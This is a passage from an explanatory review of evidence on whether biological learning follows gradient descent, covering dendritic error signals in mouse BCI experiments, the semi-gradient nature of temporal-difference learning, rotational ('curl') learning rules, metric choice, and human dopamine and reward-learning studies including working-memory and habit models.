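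The difference between the groups was small, about 0.15 standard deviations. The statistical tests counted 292 P+ and 240 P− neurons during shrinking errors, but the six mice had at most five of each type, or 30 of each in total. The tests must therefore count the same neurons on multiple days, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The consistency across the mice is better evidence.

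### Do these signals teach?

To test whether learning needs the dendritic signals, the researchers used light to activate the inhibitory cells throughout training in another group of mice (four, judging by the session counts). The opposite signals disappeared, and the classifiers could no longer distinguish success from failure. These mice did not learn, and their success rate in the last six days was 56 per cent, not significantly above chance, compared with 80 per cent in the others.

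The researchers had recalibrated the display with the light on, so the task was not harder at the start. But the light also reduced the rate of activity in the cell bodies by about four fifths. Almost any learning rule might have failed with so little activity, so the experiment shows that the mice needed normal dendrites, but not that they needed the error signals specifically.

Two other findings make the signals look less like those of textbook backpropagation. First, the signals tracked changes in the error rather than its size, so they would have faded if the pattern had stopped at the wrong angle, whereas an ordinary error signal would have persisted. This is closer to a temporal-difference error, except that the sign depends on the neuron. Second, the same opposite signals appeared in neurons that did not control the display but tended to be active together with P+ or P− neurons. The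 brain may therefore assign signals by correlation, which would take little computation but would be an imprecise guide to what each neuron contributes.

In MIT's account of the study, study leader Mark Harnett calls the result the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching in the cortex. The preprint is more cautious. Francioni and colleagues did not measure synapses, and they say it remains open how much the dendritic activity guides synaptic change and how much it helps control the display from moment to moment. They don't know where the signals come from, or whether errors pass from one cortical layer of processing to the next. The data may also fit target propagation, in which the dendrite receives a target for the neuron's activity.

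The task did not require neuron-specific errors, because with only eight or ten relevant neurons, a broadcast reward could have trained them in a reasonable number of trials. The evidence for neuron-specific signals comes from the recordings. The next step would be to change the signal at selected dendrites and see whether their synapses change accordingly.

### Changes in connections during learning

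Daie, Aitken and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle measured connections between neurons before and after learning (*Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, 2026). They trained ten mice to bring a water spout within reach by activating a single neuron in the motor cortex, and chose a new neuron for each session. Within 40 trials, the chosen neuron's activity had roughly doubled and the mice succeeded 23 percentage points more often. The activity of most of the several hundred other neurons in view hardly changed.

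After each session, the team used light to activate groups of ten neurons and recorded which others responded. In six of the mice, they repeated this with the same groups on consecutive days. Pairs of neurons whose activity became more correlated during the task tended to become more strongly connected. The relationship was very weak (a correlation of 0.06 across about 82,000 pairings) but statistically clear.

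In simulations, the team trained one artificial network by changing only the connections within its model of the motor cortex, and another by changing only the inputs from elsewhere. Backpropagation trained both in tens of trials and produced similarly selective changes in activity, so recordings of activity alone could not distinguish them. Only the network with local changes showed the link between correlations and connections that appeared in the mice. The mice's learning therefore probably involved synapses within the motor cortex, though inputs may have changed as well.

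In the conference abstract *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning*, Aitken, Rozsa and colleagues (2025), from the same group, looked for a rule that could produce such changes. They started from the exact gradient of performance and removed the parts that depend on information unavailable at a synapse. The resulting three-factor rule matched the changes in activity and connections better than many other three-factor rules.

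These results show that synaptic changes can resemble a gradient even if no neuron receives its own error signal. This is easiest to achieve when one neuron determines the reward, because the activity of the others then adds little noise. Aitken and colleagues compared their rule only with other three-factor rules, so their finding isn't evidence against neuron-specific signals in harder tasks.

### Networks that end up like brains

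The resemblance between trained networks and brains, which first drew neuroscientists to the optimisation framework, provides a different kind of evidence. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex following object training*, looked for this resemblance in how training changes the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Three macaques learned to match pictures to one of eight objects, such as an elephant or a chair, seen from many angles against varied backgrounds. Their performance rose from 0.50 to 2.82, on a scale where 0 is chance. The researchers then recorded from the inferior temporal cortex while these monkeys, and three others that had never learned the task, simply looked at pictures.

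Median selectivity for particular objects was 63 per cent higher at recording sites in the trained monkeys than in the untrained ones. The object's identity was also easier to read from the combined activity of 159 sites (3.31 against 2.70 on the same scale). Sörensen and colleagues compared these differences with changes in artificial networks whose layers correspond to stages of the visual system. Networks that adjusted their internal layers by gradient descent changed in much the same way. In the recordings, the researchers then found further effects of training that these networks had predicted, including changes unrelated to which object a picture showed.

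The successful predictions make it more plausible that the monkeys' visual cortex changed in ways that served the task. They are much weaker evidence about which signals guided the changes at the synapses. REINFORCE follows the same gradient on average using only a broadcast reward, so with enough practice it might produce similar changes. The comparison was also between different animals, with only three in each group, which makes it hard to separate the effects of training from individual differences.

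Liebana et al. followed mice throughout learning, which gave them more to compare. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. Of 40 mice, 30 reached 70 per cent accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials. The mice learned different strategies. Some responded to patches on both sides, while others learned about one side only, for example turning one way for a patch on the left and the other way whenever they saw none there. The one-sided strategy works about equally well, because there is at most one patch per trial.

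A mouse's early habits predicted which strategy it would use weeks later. Mice that favoured the left side in the first days, before they paid any attention to the patches, later tended to rely on the left patch. Their original bias then reversed, because they had to choose the right side whenever the left patch was missing.

Learning through several layers can produce this pattern. Suppose two synapses in a row link the left patch to the correct choice, each with a strength of 0.2, and two more do the same for the right patch, each with a strength of 0.1. The gradient for each synapse is multiplied by the strength of the other synapse on its path, so the synapses on the left path start to grow twice as fast as those on the right. Once the left path solves most of the task, little error remains to train the right one. With a single layer, each synapse would grow at a rate that did not depend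 on its current strength, and the small early difference would not be amplified. Liebana et al. found that standard "shallow" models, which learn values for fixed situations, could not explain the mice's progress, while a deep network trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning could.

The network needed more than one teaching signal, each updating only some of its connections. Dopamine recordings from the dorsolateral striatum of 20 mice suggested the same. In mice that relied on one side, dopamine came to respond most strongly to patches on that side. A reward there then caused only a small response, while a reward on the other side still caused a large one. Stimulating dopamine selectively strengthened particular associations and had different effects on learning from an actual reward.

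These partial signals are more specific than a broadcast to the whole brain but much less specific than a separate error for each neuron. They may be enough if each reaches a circuit with a limited function. The study gives better evidence about mechanism than a comparison of finished networks, because the model had to match the order in which mice learned and the effects of stimulation. But a computer calculated the gradients in the model's earlier layers, and it is unknown how the corresponding synapses in a mouse would get their share of the error.

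## Can learning improve performance without following a gradient?

Most theories of learning in the brain try to explain how synapses could obtain a gradient, or something close to one. But some learning rules improve performance even though their changes are not the gradient of any quantity. Temporal-difference learning, the leading model of dopamine, is often one of these rules. Richards and Kording (2023) argue in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients* that any small change that improves performance must correlate with a gradient. Both claims are true because a change can correlate with a gradient without pointing in exactly the same direction.

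### Why small improvements correlate with the gradient

As in the bar-pressing example, multiplying each synapse's small change by its entry in the gradient and adding up the products gives the change in the loss. If the loss falls, this sum is negative, so the combined change must point at least partly against the gradient. This is true whether the changes come from backpropagation, dopamine or random drift that happens to help.

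The condition is also very weak. Reversing a small change that raises the loss gives one that lowers it, so half of all possible directions qualify. If an animal improves, a researcher can infer which half its synaptic changes fell in, but not what produced them. The improvement doesn't identify the loss either because, as Bredenberg and Savin point out, an update that lowers one objective also lowers infinitely many similar ones.

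The correlation argument applies only to small changes. Suppose the bar-pressing rat, whose force is 2 when it should be 4, raises it by 5. The direction is right, but the force overshoots to 7 and the loss rises from 4 to 9. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* shows that the curvature of the loss limits how far synapses should move, even when they move downhill. A large change can also start uphill and still end at a lower loss, and the argument does not cover that case.

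### A learner that chases its own estimate

The temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV′ − V, is the difference between a target, r + γV′, and an estimate, V. Temporal-difference learning treats the target as a fixed number and adjusts only V, an update engineers call a semi-gradient. Gradient descent on δ² would adjust both V and V′ to bring the target and the estimate together, because V′ is also an estimate and depends on the same parameters.

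Leaving out the other half can be an advantage. In the earlier worked example, the cue's correct value is 1, and each trial has errors of V(cue) at the cue and 1 − V(cue) at the reward. Gradient descent on the sum of the squared errors would settle at V(cue) = 0.5, splitting the surprise evenly between the two moments. Temporal-difference learning doesn't lower the cue's value to make its arrival less surprising, so it reaches the correct value of 1.

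In other situations the semi-gradient goes badly wrong. Suppose that one synapse of strength w supplies the value of two successive situations, and that the second activates its input twice as strongly. Their values are then w and 2w. No reward ever comes, so w should be 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and w starting at 1, an update for the first situation gives

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8

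w ← 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.08

The update raises the first estimate towards its target but raises the target by more. If the learner keeps updating only the first situation, w grows by 8 per cent each time and reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. Gradient descent on ½δ² would instead reduce w from 1 to 0.936 in one update and eventually to 0.

An animal that passes through the first situation would normally experience the second too. If nothing follows the second situation, its value of 2w is too high, and correcting it lowers w by 40 per cent. One visit to each situation therefore takes w from 1 to 1.08 and then down to about 0.65.

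This idea underlies the standard guarantee, which *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) sets out. Temporal-difference learning converges if the value estimate is a weighted sum of inputs, none of them redundant, and if the learner updates each situation as often as its policy visits it. The policy must also keep returning to every situation, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The guarantee fails for nonlinear estimates, such as those of a network with several layers, which can diverge. It also fails for learners that follow one policy while learning about another. Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison notes in lecture slides that the guarantee therefore doesn't cover Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms in reinforcement learning.

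A brain probably doesn't meet the first condition of the guarantee, and it may not meet the second if it learns from imagined or selectively remembered events. Animals' expectations don't normally grow without limit, so either the conditions hold closely enough or something else, such as a ceiling on synaptic strength, limits the estimates.

Liu and Olshevsky also explain why the method works so well when it converges. Its average update often can't be the gradient of any function, but the part of the update that points towards the solution is the same, up to a constant factor, as for the gradient of a particular error. The rest of the update moves the parameters at right angles to that direction. The error combines how wrong the values are with how wrong the differences between successive values are, and the discount factor sets the balance between the two.

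### Learning in a spiral

Two parameters are enough to show what sideways movement does. Suppose they change over time according to

dw₁/dt = −w₁ − c·w₂

dw₂/dt = −w₂ + c·w₁

The best setting is zero for both, and the error is E = w₁² + w₂². When c is 0, the parameters head straight for the solution, as in gradient descent. Any other value of c adds a rotation, and they spiral in. The error changes at the rate

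dE/dt = 2w₁(−w₁ − c·w₂) + 2w₂(−w₂ + c·w₁) = −2E

The terms containing c cancel, so the error shrinks just as fast however strong the rotation is.

These changes are not the gradient of any function. If they were, the effect of w₂ on the rate of change of w₁ would equal the effect of w₁ on the rate of change of w₂, because both would be the same second derivative taken in a different order. Here the effects are −c and +c.

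The correlation argument still holds. With c = 3, parameters at (1, 0) move in the direction (−1, 3), whereas the direction of steepest descent is (−1, 0). The correlation between the two is low but positive, at 0.32. However, rotation leaves the rate of improvement unchanged only if the steps are infinitely small. With a step size of 0.1, the error falls by 19 per cent per step without rotation and by 10 per cent with c = 3, but grows by 6 per cent with c = 5.

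In *Curl Descent*, Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) argue that rotation of this kind is likely in brains. It can arise because some synapses strengthen under the same local conditions in which others weaken, or because a network mixes excitatory and inhibitory neurons. To study the effects, they trained artificial networks to imitate the output of a "teacher" network with the same layout. They used gradient descent but reversed the changes to all the synapses leaving certain neurons.

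Their smallest network had two synapses in a row, whose strengths had to multiply to a target value. With the learning rule reversed at one synapse, w₁² + w₂² stays constant, so the strengths can only move around a circle. Large enough starting strengths could reach a solution, but small ones circled forever.

In simulations with 220 neurons, the outcome depended on which layer had the reversed rules. Reversing synapses between the input and the hidden (middle) layer was safe if the hidden layer was more than about three times as large as the input. With smaller hidden layers, learning became chaotic. Synaptic strengths kept changing without settling, and performance collapsed. Reversal was less disruptive between the hidden layer and the output, where the original solutions could remain stable with up to half of the synapses reversed. Beyond that point, the error often spiked and then fell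 again as the network found a different solution.

In a nonlinear network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, reversing one of the 1,010 synapses even made learning faster than gradient descent. Gradient descent can become very slow near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but slopes down in some directions and up in others. Ninou and colleagues suggest that a temporary rise in the loss moves the network away from these points. The advantage shrank as they reversed more output synapses, but lasted until about half were reversed. It disappeared when the teacher's task was very complex, because both methods then did poorly.

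A temporary rise is compatible with Richards and Kording's argument, which concerns only the steps that improve performance, but it does mean that a successful rule needn't correlate with the gradient at every moment. However, these networks had few layers, one output and random inputs. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* points out that no alternative has displaced stochastic gradient descent on large practical problems.

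### The gradient depends on the ruler

The steepest direction is the one that lowers the loss most for a given distance travelled. For synapses, researchers have to choose how to measure the distance between two sets of strengths, and the rule they choose is called a metric. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that different metrics give different gradients of the same loss.

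The strength of a synapse could mean, for example, the voltage it produces in the dendrite or the voltage that reaches the cell body. *Natural-gradient learning for spiking neurons* points out that this choice can markedly change how a network learns. Suppose that the rat's second synapse lies far out on a dendrite, and only a tenth of its voltage reaches the cell body. Its strength at the cell body, w₂, is 0.5, and the gradient step from the opening example raises it by 0.4. Its strength in the dendrite is v = 10w₂, and the loss written in terms of v is (w₁ + 0.2v − 4)². A gradient step on v with the same step size raises v by 0.04, which raises w₂ by only 0.004, a hundredth as much as before.

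The claim that the brain minimises some loss by gradient descent is therefore not enough to predict how its synapses will change. For n synapses, the metric has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, or about half a million for 1,000 synapses, and each entry may vary with the synapses' strengths. Surace and colleagues suggest using biology to narrow the choice of metric. The metric might reflect the energy needed to change a synapse, treat all neurons of one type alike, or assign equal distances to equal percentage changes in synaptic strength.

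Almost any successful learning rule counts as gradient descent if theorists can choose the metric freely. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove this for a wide class of rules that lower a loss through small changes. They use the loss and the update to construct a metric in which that update is the direction of steepest descent. This works even for the spiral, if the metric turns as the parameters do. They also allow for temporary rises in the loss by averaging it over a period. Mathematicians who call a rule "the gradient of nothing" are therefore assuming ordinary distances.

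How much the metric has to distort those distances is informative. If an update makes an angle ψ with the ordinary steepest direction, the metric must weight some directions more heavily than others by a factor of at least

(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

This is 1 for a perfect match, about 14 at 60 degrees and about 13,000 at 89 degrees. Shoji and colleagues think their proof supports the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. It seems better to read the proof as a warning, because a metric calculated from each update afterwards can't be used to predict the next one. Ninou and colleagues add that the proof doesn't always cover their own rule, because a network that circles forever never lowers its average loss.

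### Multiplying instead of adding

Ordinary gradient descent adds to or subtracts from a synapse's strength without regard to how strong it already is. This fits real synapses poorly. An excitatory synapse can't become inhibitory, but subtraction can push a weak one's strength below zero. Measured strengths also follow a roughly log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), with many weak synapses and a few very strong ones.

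In *Brain-like learning with exponentiated gradients*, Cornford and colleagues propose multiplying instead:

w ← w × exp(−ηg)

where g is the synapse's entry in the ordinary gradient and η is the step size. Suppose two synapses have strengths of 0.1 and 1, with g = 2 for both and η = 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts 0.2 from each, leaving −0.1 and 0.8. The multiplicative rule reduces both by about 18 per cent, to 0.082 and 0.82. The weak synapse stays excitatory and the strong one changes ten times as much.

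Artificial networks trained this way developed synaptic strengths with a roughly log-normal distribution. They also learned better than networks trained by ordinary gradient descent when only a few inputs mattered, and they coped better when synapses were removed. The rule still uses the gradient, and small updates still run against it, so it replaces additive changes but not the gradient. The match with measured strengths is indirect evidence, because other processes can also produce a log-normal distribution, including random growth and shrinkage in proportion to a synapse's size.

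### Departing from the gradient to protect old skills

The gradient of the current task contains no information about earlier ones. Suppose a neuron has two synapses, both starting at strength 0. In the first task, only the first input is active and the output should be 1, so the strengths become (1, 0). In the second task, both inputs are active and the output should be 0. Gradient descent on the second task lowers both strengths equally, to (0.5, −0.5). This solves the second task, but the output in the first task drops to 0.5. Changing only the second synapse would give (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

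Scott and Frank (2024), in *Beyond gradients*, turn this into a general method by splitting each synaptic change into two factors:

change in the synapse from input j to neuron i = uᵢ × vⱼ

The factor v determines which inputs are reweighted, and u determines how much each receiving neuron's response should change. In gradient descent, v is the activity of the inputs and u comes from the neurons' errors. Scott and Frank propose that the brain can adjust the two factors separately, for instance by temporarily making some neurons more excitable. Two episodes of learning affect each other only if both their u factors and their v factors overlap, so a network can protect an old skill by removing the overlap in either u or v. In the two-synapse example, the network removes the first task's input pattern from v, which leaves only the second synapse free to change.

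In one simulation, a network learned 80 tasks in sequence, each pairing a random pattern of 100 inputs with a target pattern of 20 outputs. With gradient descent, it had completely forgotten the first task by the end. With the overlap in v removed, it forgot very little, and its synapses came close to the best solution for all 80 tasks together. However, new tasks started from a larger error. Each protected pattern also uses up one of the 100 independent input directions, so the network would eventually have none left for new tasks. When two tasks have something in common, the same method can increase the overlap instead, so that learning one helps with the other.

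The updates still lower the current task's loss, so they meet the correlation test even though they use only part of the gradient. The network detected a new task by how much the task's input pattern differed from earlier ones, and Scott and Frank leave open how a brain would know when to protect old learning. In Ghosh and Zador's mice, striatal synapses kept a record of the first rule after the animals had learned the opposite one. This method would produce that kind of preservation, but other mechanisms could too.

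### Telling the two apart

Brain-computer interface tasks are well suited to testing whether learning follows a gradient, because the experimenter knows how each chosen neuron affects performance. But a positive correlation between synaptic changes and the gradient would show only that the animal was improving. A weak correlation wouldn't be evidence against gradient descent either, because synapses also change for reasons unrelated to the task. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance* calculates that a large share of such unrelated change is compatible with a mechanism that computes gradients accurately.

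A more revealing experiment would test whether synapses influence each other's learning equally. The experimenter would slightly strengthen synapse A and measure how this alters the rate at which B changes, then do the reverse. Under gradient descent with ordinary distances, the two effects are equal whatever the objective. In the spiral they are opposite. Many temporal-difference learners would also fail this test, so failure wouldn't mean that learning was inefficient. The test also depends on units. If the experimenter measured A in the dendrite and B at the cell body, the effects could look unequal even under true gradient descent.

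Another test, which avoids that problem, is whether synaptic strengths keep circulating in the same direction while the task stays the same. Simple gradient descent could not explain this for any fixed metric and objective, because the loss would have to fall all the way around a closed loop and yet end where it began. Random drift would occasionally produce a loop, but without a consistent direction. Gradient descent with momentum, in which past changes carry over into new ones, can also spiral, so experimenters would have to rule that out.

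Testing synapses pair by pair in a learning animal would be extremely difficult. *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* takes the more practical approach of fitting a rule to recordings of neural activity or behaviour. The fitted rule predicts each synapse's change from the activity on both sides of it, its current strength and a shared reward signal. Researchers could then use the rule to calculate how synapses affect each other's learning. They could also check whether stronger synapses change more under the same conditions, as they should if updates are multiplicative.

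## How much of this has been shown in people?

Most of the evidence so far about dopamine and synapses comes from mice, rats, monkeys and birds. Researchers can't make a person's dopamine neurons sensitive to light or cut a slice from their striatum after training, so they rely on drugs, on patients who need brain surgery, and on the choices people make. This evidence supports a link between dopamine and reward learning in humans. It is much less certain that people learn by gradually adjusting stored values, and several large studies since 2025 suggest that they mostly don't learn this way in the usual laboratory tasks.

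### Drugs that raise or lower dopamine

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and patients take drugs that partly make up for the loss. *By Carrot or by Stick* (Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly, 2004) compared 30 patients with 19 healthy people of similar age. The participants learned by trial and error which symbol in a pair was more often correct. Patients off their medication learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones, and medication reversed this. The result fits the account of D1 and D2 neurons from the slice experiments. Extra dopamine should help D1 neurons learn from bursts, but it may also fill in the dips that D2 neurons learn from.

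Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues tested healthy people in 2006. According to the medical news service HealthDay, 39 adults took levodopa (which the brain converts into dopamine), haloperidol (which blocks dopamine receptors) or a placebo, then played a similar game for money. The levodopa group won the most but lost no less than the others. The drugs also changed the size of the prediction errors seen in scans of the striatum. When the team put those sizes into a standard value-learning model, the model reproduced each group's choices.

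This result came from groups of about 13 people each, so it needs repeating. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 dopamine studies in healthy volunteers. Raising dopamine slightly improved reward learning, or sensitivity to reward, (by 0.26 standard deviations) and had no clear effect on learning from punishment.

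Even this small effect depends on how the drugs are classified. Low doses of some drugs act mainly on receptors that dopamine neurons use to limit how much dopamine they release, so a drug that normally imitates dopamine can reduce its release. The researchers reversed the sign of the effect in such studies, and their conclusion about reward learning changed without that reversal. Few studies estimated learning rates, and those that did showed no clear pattern.

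Dopamine drugs also affect behaviour in ways that have little to do with learning. In the same meta-analysis, people with raised dopamine worked faster or harder for rewards, an effect of 0.32 standard deviations. In *Dopaminergic Drugs Modulate Learning Rates and Perseveration in Parkinson's Patients*, Rutledge, Lazzaro and colleagues (2009) found that medication changed both patients' learning rates and their perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of reward. If a study measures only how often people choose the better option, researchers could mistake either effect for a change in learning.

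### Recordings during brain surgery

Surgeons can treat Parkinson's disease by implanting an electrode deep in the brain, often while the patient is awake. In 2009, Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues used these operations to record from the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons. Ten patients drew cards from two decks for virtual money. According to HealthDay's *Substantia Nigra Shows Role in Reinforcement Learning*, the patients chose the better deck 52.5 per cent of the time at first and 70 per cent later. The neurons fired more after unexpected gains than after unexpected losses, but not when the gains and losses were expected.

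This is what a reward prediction error should look like, but the disease had killed many of the cells' neighbours, and the team could only infer from the cells' electrical behaviour that they released dopamine. The same uncertainty applies to *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals* (Davis, Perl and colleagues, 2026). Patients in that study played a game in which another player proposes how to split some money. Probable dopamine neurons signalled whether an offer was better or worse than the patient had come to regard as normal, and did so more strongly when the other player seemed to be human than when it was a computer.

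Dopamine itself is harder to measure. Researchers lower a thin carbon fibre into the striatum, rapidly vary its voltage and estimate the dopamine level from the resulting current. *Sub-Second Dopamine Detection in Human Striatum* (Kishida, Sandberg and colleagues, 2011) showed that this was feasible in one patient. Five years later, *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals* reported measurements from 17 patients who bet on a market. Dopamine reflected the ordinary reward prediction error combined with a counterfactual error, a term that the standard temporal-difference error lacks. The counterfactual error compares the outcome with what a different bet would have earned, so a better-than-expected outcome might leave dopamine unchanged if a larger bet would have won much more.

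Other samples have been even smaller. *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making* had five patients, and a 2023 study had three. The three patients' dopamine reflected prediction errors for both rewards and punishments, but at different times after the outcome. According to the news site Refractor, researchers can take such measurements only during invasive surgery.

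Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026) avoided surgery by measuring dopamine in the nose. In *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, they recorded rapid changes in dopamine in the tissue that detects smells while healthy participants learned to predict either a drink or money. The largest responses shifted from the reward to the cue that predicted it, as they had in Schultz's monkeys, and adjusted quickly when the researchers changed the size or timing of the money without warning. This is the closest match yet between fast dopamine signals in healthy people and the temporal-difference error. But dopamine in the nose doesn't reach synapses in the striatum, so it can't be the signal that changes them and can at most follow the same error.

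None of these recordings shows that the signal causes learning. Stimulation experiments might show this, but their results so far are mixed. Ramayya, Pedisich and colleagues (2017), in *Proximity of Substantia Nigra Microstimulation to Putative GABAergic Neurons*, found that weak electrical pulses in the substantia nigra changed how patients learned. The size of the change depended on how close the electrode was to neurons that probably release GABA, an inhibitory chemical, rather than dopamine.

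Hirschbichler, Lagrata and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulation of the human ventral tegmental area increases strategic betting*, studied patients who had electrodes in the ventral tegmental area to treat severe headaches. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the same region in rats, but in these patients the aim was to inhibit it. The patients learned which of two options paid better, relearned when the options swapped, and bet on each choice. Turning the stimulation on did not affect their learning, but it made their bets depend less on the previous bet and more on the value of the current choice.

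The lack of an effect on learning counts against the idea that dopamine from this region acts as a learning signal in people, but not decisively. The electrode may not have blocked the brief bursts that matter, or the substantia nigra may have supplied enough dopamine. The patients might also have solved the task another way, for example by remembering the last few outcomes.

### Why a scan can't show a synapse changing

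Many more people have done reward-learning tasks in a brain scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen in blood, which changes when nearby tissue becomes more active. Many fMRI studies have found activity in the striatum that rises and falls with the reward prediction error. Schonberg (2010) notes that the scanner measures general metabolism rather than the release of any particular chemical, so the scans alone cannot show that this activity reflects dopamine. Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague (2016), in *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum*, made the first human comparison of the fMRI signal with dopamine release in the same task, but the two sets of measurements came from different people.

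Synapses are even harder to observe. A typical scan divides the brain into cubes about 3 millimetres wide. If 100 trillion synapses are spread evenly through a brain of 1.2 litres, each cube contains about two billion of them. Learning could strengthen half of the synapses in a cube and weaken the rest without changing the total activity. Activity can also change without any change in synapses if the person pays more attention or another region sends more input. Scans taken before and after learning can show that a region responds differently, but not where the change responsible occurred.

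### Working memory and habit

If scans can't reveal how synapses change, we might still be able to infer from behaviour what kind of rule they follow. Models that gradually adjust stored values, as temporal-difference learning does, fit human choices well in many experiments. But people also have working memory, which holds a few items for a short time, and someone who remembers which button worked last time can look like a fast value learner.

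In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) separated the two by varying how much people had to remember. She analysed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children, older adults and people with schizophrenia. In most of the datasets, people saw two to six pictures per block and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. They were nearly perfect after a few attempts with two pictures but improved gradually with six, as expected if they were relying on a slower process.

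Each picture had two wrong keys, and the test was which of them people pressed when they made a mistake. Suppose the left-hand and right-hand keys are both wrong for the cat, and someone has tried the left-hand key twice but never the right-hand one. A value learner who makes another mistake should tend to press the right-hand key, because two bad outcomes have lowered the value of the left-hand one. People did avoid their earlier errors when there were few pictures, but with six pictures this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that had blocks of that size. Late in learning, people in two datasets repeated old errors more often than they tried new ones.

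Models that combined working memory with ordinary value learning could not reproduce this pattern, even if the value learner ignored bad outcomes altogether. Something had to be pushing people back towards their errors. The best model therefore has two parts. Working memory stores each new outcome at once, with a learning rate of 1, but forgets quickly and has little room. The other part is a habit-like process that strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed:

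H ← H + α(1 − H)

This formula doesn't include the reward. The link still gets stronger after an error, although in the model the step can be smaller than after a correct response.

On its own, such a habit learns nothing useful because it repeats whatever the person did before. Working memory can make it useful by steering the choices it copies. Suppose there are two keys, working memory picks the correct one 80 per cent of the time, and each process controls half of the choices. At first the habit has no preference, so the person is right 65 per cent of the time. Once the habit matches that rate, the overall rate rises to 72.5 per cent. The habit then copies the new rate, and so on until both processes reach 80 per cent. If a distraction then disables working memory, the habit still favours the correct key. In Collins's simulations, the habit performed at chance by itself, but with enough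 help from working memory it learned a policy much like that of a value learner.

The rule is almost the same as the one for the action prediction errors that Greenstreet and colleagues found in the tail of the mouse striatum. The main difference is that early choices are guided by reward prediction errors in Greenstreet's model and by working memory in Collins's.

Together, the two processes are still optimisation in the weak sense, because people earn more reward as they learn. The habit's changes also align with the gradient of expected reward, but only while working memory is choosing well. If the correct key changed, the habit would at first push people towards the wrong one.

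### Models with richer memories

Collins compared models she had written by hand, so a better value-learning model might exist that nobody has thought of. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues addressed this by using artificial neural networks to find the learning rule. Their 862 participants repeatedly chose among four options, whose payoffs ranged from 1 to 100 points and drifted over 150 trials. They fitted several models to most of the participants and tested how well the models predicted other participants' choices.

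| Model | What can affect the new value of the chosen option | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best handwritten value learner | Its old value and the reward, by a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| Network in place of the formula | Its old value and the reward, by any formula | 60.8% |
| Network with context | The reward and the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Network with memory | The reward and a flexible record of past rewards | 68.3% |
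| Unrestricted network | Anything in the history of choices and rewards | 68.3% |

Chance would be 25 per cent. In the second row, the network could use any formula but was given only the old value and the new reward. It learned a formula close to the usual one and predicted choices no better. Whatever the formula, a single stored value per option doesn't contain enough information to explain what people do.

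For example, if one option gives 90 points and then 70, and another gives 50 and then 70, a learner that keeps a running average will value the first more highly. But people were more likely to stay with an option like the second, as if they expected its rise to continue. The network with memory did the same. It tracked recent rewards and the long-run level of reward separately, and used them to adjust how strongly it reacted to each new reward, rather than calculating prediction errors to update its values.

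One limitation is that Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everybody. A flexible network can use early choices to adjust its predictions to the type of person making them, and some of its advantage might come from that. Further analyses suggested that this could not explain the main results, but the researchers do not rule out that it contributed.

A network that predicts well can still be hard to interpret. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write thousands of short programs that predict choices, kept and revised the best, and simplified them in a second stage. For the human task, the programs at first seemed to correct the chosen option's value by part of the error. Removing pieces of the code showed that a simpler rule was enough, in which the latest reward replaces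 the old value entirely. If an option had a value of 50 and gave a reward of 80, its value became 80, whereas an ordinary learner with a learning rate of 0.3 would have raised it to 59.

The values of the other options drifted towards a recent average of all rewards. This drift also explains the preference for rising payoffs. Whether an option pays 90 then 70 or 50 then 70, its value ends at 70, but the alternatives end with a higher value after the 90 than after the 50. The programs therefore implied that only the latest reward encourages people to repeat a choice, while earlier ones encourage them to switch. The researchers checked the data and found this pattern.

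The human data seem to be the same as those used by Eckstein and colleagues, and the teams overlap, so this isn't independent confirmation of their work. The programs for other species differed from the human ones. Those for fruit flies kept an ordinary error-driven rule with a changing learning rate, and those for rats combined several learning processes. Kasenberg and colleagues treat all the programs as hypotheses that need further experiments.

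### What a five-minute task can reveal

Defenders of value learning can reply that these tasks are easy to solve by memory. A block lasts only a few minutes, and each picture in Collins's tasks appeared 10 to 15 times. The drifting task also favours relying on recent rewards. Payoffs moved by about 3 points per trial, and random noise added about 4. By my calculation, an ideal learner who knew these figures would move its estimate about half of the way to each new reward from an option it kept choosing. When it returned to an option after ten trials away, it would move about four fifths of the way. Replacing the old value entirely is close to this, so the task can't show what people do when single outcomes are unreliable.

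Collins partly answered this objection with a task in which the feedback was sometimes misleading. The habit model again fitted best, but the dataset included only 34 people, and the feedback was right at least 77 per cent of the time. She acknowledges that a model with all three processes (working memory, habit and value learning) could reproduce the pattern of errors, though it fitted less well overall. Value learning may therefore occur without much affecting choices in these tasks.

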